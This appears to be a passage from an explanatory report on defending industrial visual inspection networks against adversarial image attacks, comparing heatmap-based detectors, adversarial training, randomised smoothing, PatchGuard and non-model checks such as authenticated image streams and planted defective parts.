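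*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) showed that an attacker can fool a classifier and its heatmap together. Nicholas Carlini re-tested the detector from *Attacks Meet Interpretability* in 2019 and found that an attacker could get past it too. Ma and Ye found that the detector could catch three such images when they changed its setting from 60 to 5, but at 5 it flagged nearly everything.

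Few of the other detectors have faced such a test. Ko and Lim gave their attackers full access to the classifier, but the attacks didn't take the autoencoders into account. Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work, noting that they would be difficult because the SHAP calculation provides no gradient to follow. The lack of a gradient is unlikely to protect a detector for long, since Khan and Krawczyk got around a similar obstacle when they attacked an anomaly detector.

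A researcher in Karlsruhe found in 2026 that explanations can also help an attacker, including in industrial vision.

One defence is to use several explanation methods at once, as do X-Ensemble and ExAD, two earlier detectors that Bhusal and colleagues describe. A perturbation that keeps a Grad-CAM map normal might still disturb a LIME map, so the attacker has to satisfy more conditions within the same limit on perturbation size. How much this helps depends on how different the methods are. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all use the same network's gradients, so an attack that misleads one may well mislead the others.

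Combining methods also affects false alarms. If any one of three methods can raise an alarm, and each has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the line could get up to six false alarms a day instead of two. If all three must agree, false alarms become rarer, but the attacker only needs to keep one of the three maps looking normal.

Another option is to use explanations that are harder to manipulate. Integrated Gradients gives more stable maps than plain gradients. DiffGradCAM resisted tampering much better than Grad-CAM, but Piland and colleagues tested it on retrained networks, not altered images. A map that barely responds to small changes in the image is hard for an adaptive attacker to control, but it may not respond to an ordinary attack either. A detector therefore needs a map that stays steady under harmless noise but changes when the network relies on the wrong evidence.

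Bhusal and colleagues tested their detector against adaptive attackers. They report that it remains competitive with other detectors, and that attacking the prediction and the explanation together takes more computation. The extra computation is a modest obstacle on a factory line, where the attacker may need to alter only a few images an hour.

The detector may be harder to obtain. An intruder who copies the classifier from an industrial server, such as the one at Drachten, also gets the detector if both are on the same machine. If the detector runs on a separate computer with its own copy of the camera's pictures, the intruder must also break into that computer or guess which explanation method and threshold the factory uses.

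## What protects an inspection line better?

An attack detector that reads heatmaps gives the attacker a second program to fool. Adversarial training instead changes the classifier itself so that attacked images still get the right label. Other protections check the image stream, the equipment or the parts without relying on a neural network.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

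min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation within the budget that raises an image's loss the most. E is the average over the training images, and the outer part looks for weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. Nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
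2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to find a δ that raises the loss.
3. Hold each δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

With ten PGD steps, each training update needs eleven backward passes instead of one. The extra computation runs on the training server, and the finished network inspects parts as fast as one of the same design trained normally.

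Replacing PGD with FGSM makes training take much less computation, but it can fail in a way that tests on clean images don't reveal. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained networks this way on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 4/255, the network was 87.86% accurate on clean images and 61.58% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With a budget of 8/255, it was still 84.89% accurate on clean images but 0% accurate under attack.

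Researchers are still trying to make fast adversarial training reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard, all four runs succeeded, reaching 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A slower method that takes several attack steps still did better, but it required several times as much computation.

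### What it achieves and what it costs

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model for each set of images.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
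|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

These were the best results on the leaderboard in July 2026, although its newest model dates from 2024. All three use *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations around the average in a trained network's features.

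The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. When Bunzel compared adversarially trained models to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An inspection network with two or three classes might lose less, but the leaderboard has no factory images to test this.

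Even a smaller loss would matter on a production line. If adversarial training raised the false reject rate from 1% to 5% on the line that inspects 20,000 parts a day, the line would discard 995 good parts daily instead of 199, even if no one attacked it.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary network on PGD examples. Robust accuracy rose by 4.7 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the perturbation budget, and clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points. The paper suggests that the attacked examples made up for a shortage of training data. Factories often have few pictures of defects, so they might benefit in the same way, but the network in the paper classified measurements over time, not images.

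The most robust models need far more data and computing power than a factory normally has. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 95.76% clean accuracy. They trained the network for 10,000 passes on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, using mostly artificial images from a generative model. With a smaller network, accuracy under PGD was 56.85% after training on real images alone and 73.77% after training on a mixture with 90% artificial images. A factory could try to generate pictures of double prints, but it would have to check that they resembled real ones.

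### What adversarial training misses

AutoAttack has full access to the network's weights, so robust accuracy measured with it already accounts for an attacker who knows about the defence. Few explanation-based detectors have been tested against such an attacker.

Adversarial training protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness as "highly budget-specific". Its model trained with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 was only moderately robust when tested with a different budget. An intruder who controls the camera isn't limited to the budget the factory used in training, and may also use a transparency attack or substitute an old picture of a good part.

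Tests with a substitute network can also overstate how robust a model is. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested an adversarially trained DenseNet-201, which was 64.10% accurate on clean images, against attack images made on a smaller network of the same family. Accuracy fell to 46.60% when the smaller network had ordinary training, and to 6.85% when it was also adversarially trained. An outsider can train a substitute this way too, so the factory should include an adversarially trained substitute in its tests.

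Adversarial training also raises no alarm, so even when it defeats an attack, nobody learns that someone has broken into the camera.

### Guarantees from random noise

Robust accuracy measures how often a network is correct under known attacks, and a better attack may lower it. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the prediction. A common way to obtain this guarantee is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and chooses the most frequent class.

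If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability *p* above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below *R* can change the answer:

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The software can only estimate *p*, so it uses a cautious lower bound. Suppose σ is 0.25, or 64 grey levels, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a logo image "double print". Then *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives *R* = 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

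That allows a large change to one pixel but only a tiny change to every pixel at once. Moving each of a logo image's 79,200 pixels by ε produces a perturbation of length ε√79,200, or about 281ε. The guarantee therefore covers changes of up to just over half a grey level at every pixel. Covering 8/255 at every pixel would need an *R* of roughly 8.8, about 14 times as large.

Knowing the method doesn't help an attacker, because the guarantee covers every perturbation within *R*. But the guarantee is only that the answer won't change, so if the network mistakes a faint double print for a good one, smoothing may guarantee the wrong answer. It also doesn't cover a replaced picture, or a shift of the whole image that exceeds *R*.

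The noise might also hide the flow lines on a shaver cap, though a bold logo may remain recognizable. Running the classifier 1,000 times would take a minute per part at 0.06 seconds per run, the speed of the steel classifier on a laptop. Faster hardware can process many copies at once, and the factory can use fewer copies if it accepts a smaller *R*.

### PatchGuard

Adversarial training needs attacked images of every class, but an anomaly detector is trained only on images of good parts. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) solves this by making artificial defects. It uses Grad-CAM to find the object in an image of a good part, chooses a point on the object, and distorts a rectangle around that point. Because the defect's location is known, each patch of the image can be labelled as normal or defective.

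They then train a vision transformer on the good pictures, the artificial defects and PGD-attacked versions of both. An extra loss term encourages each patch to draw information from many others, which makes it harder for a few altered patches to control the result.

PatchGuard and ten earlier detectors were tested with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack raised the anomaly scores of good areas and lowered those of defective ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating defective parts from good ones.

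| Collection | Ten earlier detectors, attacked | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.000–0.137 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| VisA | 0.002–0.145 | 0.885 | 0.743 |
| BTAD | 0.021–0.109 | 0.853 | 0.821 |
| MPDD | 0.028–0.157 | 0.854 | 0.686 |
| WFDD (woven fabric) | 0.033–0.163 | 0.842 | 0.650 |

Under attack, the earlier detectors ranked almost every good part as more defective than the bad ones, although seven of them had scored at least 0.98 on clean MVTec-AD images. Adversarial training alone was not enough. Nafez and colleagues retrained six existing detectors on attacked images, and the best scored only 0.267 on MVTec-AD under attack.

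The choice of network also mattered. PatchGuard's AUROC under attack was 0.276 with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer. That version also scored each patch separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network. Still, a factory can't assume that the method will work with its existing CNN.

Adversarial training makes PatchGuard less accurate on clean images. Its AUROC on clean MVTec-AD images was 0.881, compared with 0.947 without adversarial training. Suppose again that the scores for good and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the factory accepts a false reject rate of 10%. PatchGuard would then catch about 65% of defects on clean images and 31% under attack, while an ordinary detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 98% on clean images. A factory that switched from that detector to PatchGuard would limit the damage from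 an attack that might never happen, but it would miss many more defects every day.

PatchGuard did much worse on some products than on average. For screws, its AUROC was 0.554 on clean images, barely better than chance, and 0.566 under attack. For capsules, it rose from 0.718 on clean images to 0.796 under attack. A worst-case attack should never help the detector, since the attacker could leave the images alone. The attack was therefore not the strongest possible for these products, perhaps because it changed the scores of all patches, while the verdict depends only on the five highest. PatchGuard's true robustness may be lower than the table's figures.

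Khan and Krawczyk's two-part defence reduces accuracy only slightly on clean MVTec-AD images, but processing the shifted copies takes time. Under attack, their correction of the patch descriptions had a slightly higher AUROC without the shifts (0.784) than with them (0.762). The shifts mainly helped to locate the defect, so a station that only passes or rejects parts could leave them out and save most of that time.

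### The Philips clustering detector

A separate attack detector leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) built one for the decorative part of a Philips shaver. Their dataset had 1,194 images, some unaltered and the rest attacked with PGD.

The best version of the detection method reduces each image to a single number, its structural similarity to a plain white picture, based on brightness, contrast and structure. An algorithm called DBSCAN then groups images with similar values, without needing labels or being told how many groups to find. It formed two groups, one clean and one attacked, and misgrouped at most one image.

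The rest of the evaluation makes this result hard to trust. A simpler clustering algorithm, k-means, separated the two kinds of image perfectly with every set of features. Two supervised models, which were trained on the correct labels, did hardly better than chance on the same features. Their best score was 0.0228 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.511 or 0.489.

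If one number separates two groups perfectly, a supervised model only has to learn a cut-off. Logistic regression, one of the two models, should do this easily. Its failure suggests an error in the labels, the training or the reported scores. Rožanec and colleagues do not explain the contradiction.

The attack was also too easy to detect. The researchers say that people can see the difference between attacked and unaltered images, and acknowledge that their measure may miss subtler changes. A perturbation of two grey levels would hardly alter an image's similarity to a white picture. An adaptive attacker would also need to keep only one number normal, which is much easier than imitating a whole heatmap.

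The test also doesn't show that false alarms would be rare enough. If about half the images were clean, even a result with no false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, or 100 a day on a line that inspects 20,000 parts daily. The detector is fast and needs no labels, but a factory would have to test it again with small perturbations and on several days of ordinary production.

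### Checks outside the model

Many attacks fail if the intruder can't alter the image unnoticed, or if someone checks the part itself. These measures don't depend on how the network works:

| Measure | What it blocks or catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated image stream | Images altered, replaced or replayed between camera and server | A compromised camera, a pattern on the part or lens, changes on the server after the check |
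| Access control and separate network zones | Many intrusions and thefts of the model | Misuse by authorized staff, altered parts from a supplier |
| Signed model file | A replaced or poisoned model | Evasion attacks, copying of the model |
| Second sensor or measurement | Attacks on one sensor's data | Defects that only the first sensor can see, attacks on both |
| Manual checks of passed parts | Escapes from any cause, if there are enough | A few escapes among thousands of parts |
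| Planted defective parts | Attacks that affect most defective parts | Attacks on one batch or supplier |
| Charts of reject rates | Large, sudden changes | Small attacks, changes hidden by normal variation |

To authenticate an image, the camera uses a secret key to compute a short code from the pixels and a running number. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes the code, and the running number prevents an intruder from reusing an old image. Gradients don't help an attacker who lacks the key. False alarms should be very rare, because only faults in transmission or equipment would cause them.

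Old cameras may not be able to add the code, but a small computer next to the camera could, which would leave only a short cable unprotected. The server should check the code immediately before classification, because an intruder on the server could alter the image after the check.

If the model file is signed, the server refuses to load a file with the wrong signature. This stops an intruder from replacing the network but not from altering images. Encrypting the file and restricting who can read it would do more to keep an attacker from computing gradients.

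The second measurement should use different physical evidence. For instance, a reflectance sensor at a logo station could measure how much light the printed area returns, since a double print usually covers more of the plastic with pigment. Suppose such a sensor catches 80% of bad prints and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, independently of the network. In the earlier example, an attack on every defective image let 70 of 100 defective parts through. The sensor would reduce this to 14 but raise daily false rejects from 199 to 396. Running a second network on the same image would protect the line less, because an adversarial image that fools one network often fools another.

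Manual checks work best if the inspector looks at the part rather than the stored image, which an intruder may have replaced. In the earlier example, daily samples of 1,000 passed parts would contain about one defective part every ten days in normal production, about one a day if the attacker altered a quarter of the images of defective parts, and about 3.5 a day under the full attack.

Planting defective parts tests the whole line, from the lens to the reject gate, so it can also reveal an intruder who changes only the verdict. Suppose staff send five such parts through the line each day and raise an alarm if at least two pass inspection. With the network's normal 98% detection rate, chance would cause a false alarm on about 0.4% of days, or one or two a year. The full attack would trigger the alarm on 97% of days. The attack on a quarter of the images would trigger it on only 24% of days,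 but the chance of at least one alarm within ten days would be 94%.

Staff have to remove any planted part that gets through, and they need to vary the defects and the timing so that an intruder can't recognize the test. The planted parts should resemble real production. If a supplier puts an adversarial pattern on its own parts, planted parts without the pattern will fail inspection as usual, and the test will miss the attack. A manual check of that supplier's parts would work better in this case.

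### Where explanations still help

Explanations are more useful when an engineer has time to study them. Clement and colleagues used heatmaps to improve a network that outlines cables and towers in photographs. An expert saw that the network struggled when the background contained objects similar to cables. The expert then enlarged the outlines of thin cables in the training labels and added labels for confusing objects such as road markings.

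After retraining, the overlap between predicted and true cable areas rose from 55.06% to 58.11%. The results for the three types of tower hardly changed. The study included no comparison with an expert who saw only the network's mistakes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps. But a misleading heatmap does little harm here, because the engineer can test the retrained network before using it.

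Heatmaps can also show that a network relies on the background. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec-AD with random textures. Common anomaly detectors performed 1.7 to 16 percentage points worse, and false signals appeared especially in the corners of the images. At an inspection station, similar highlights away from the part would be a reason to crop the image or change the fixture. An engineer could then confirm the problem by changing the background and checking whether the scores change.

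Explanations can contribute to other defences too. PatchGuard, by Nafez and colleagues, uses Grad-CAM to place artificial defects. Under attack on MVTec-AD, it had an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.665 for the best of four other ways of making defects. The methods also distort images differently, so Grad-CAM may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues, who masked images with Grad-CAM, also retrained their network on the masked images.

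After an alarm, an investigator can examine one suspicious part instead of 20,000 images. The investigator would first photograph the part again with a trusted camera and run the network on both pictures. If the predictions differ, heatmaps can show where the evidence changed. By then the investigator knows the part's true class and can draw both heatmaps for that class, so a change in the predicted class doesn't confuse the comparison. Even a slow method such as LIME is practical for a single part. A changed heatmap still wouldn't prove an attack, because a different position or light could have caused it. The investigator would also need the camera's logs and the image's authentication code.
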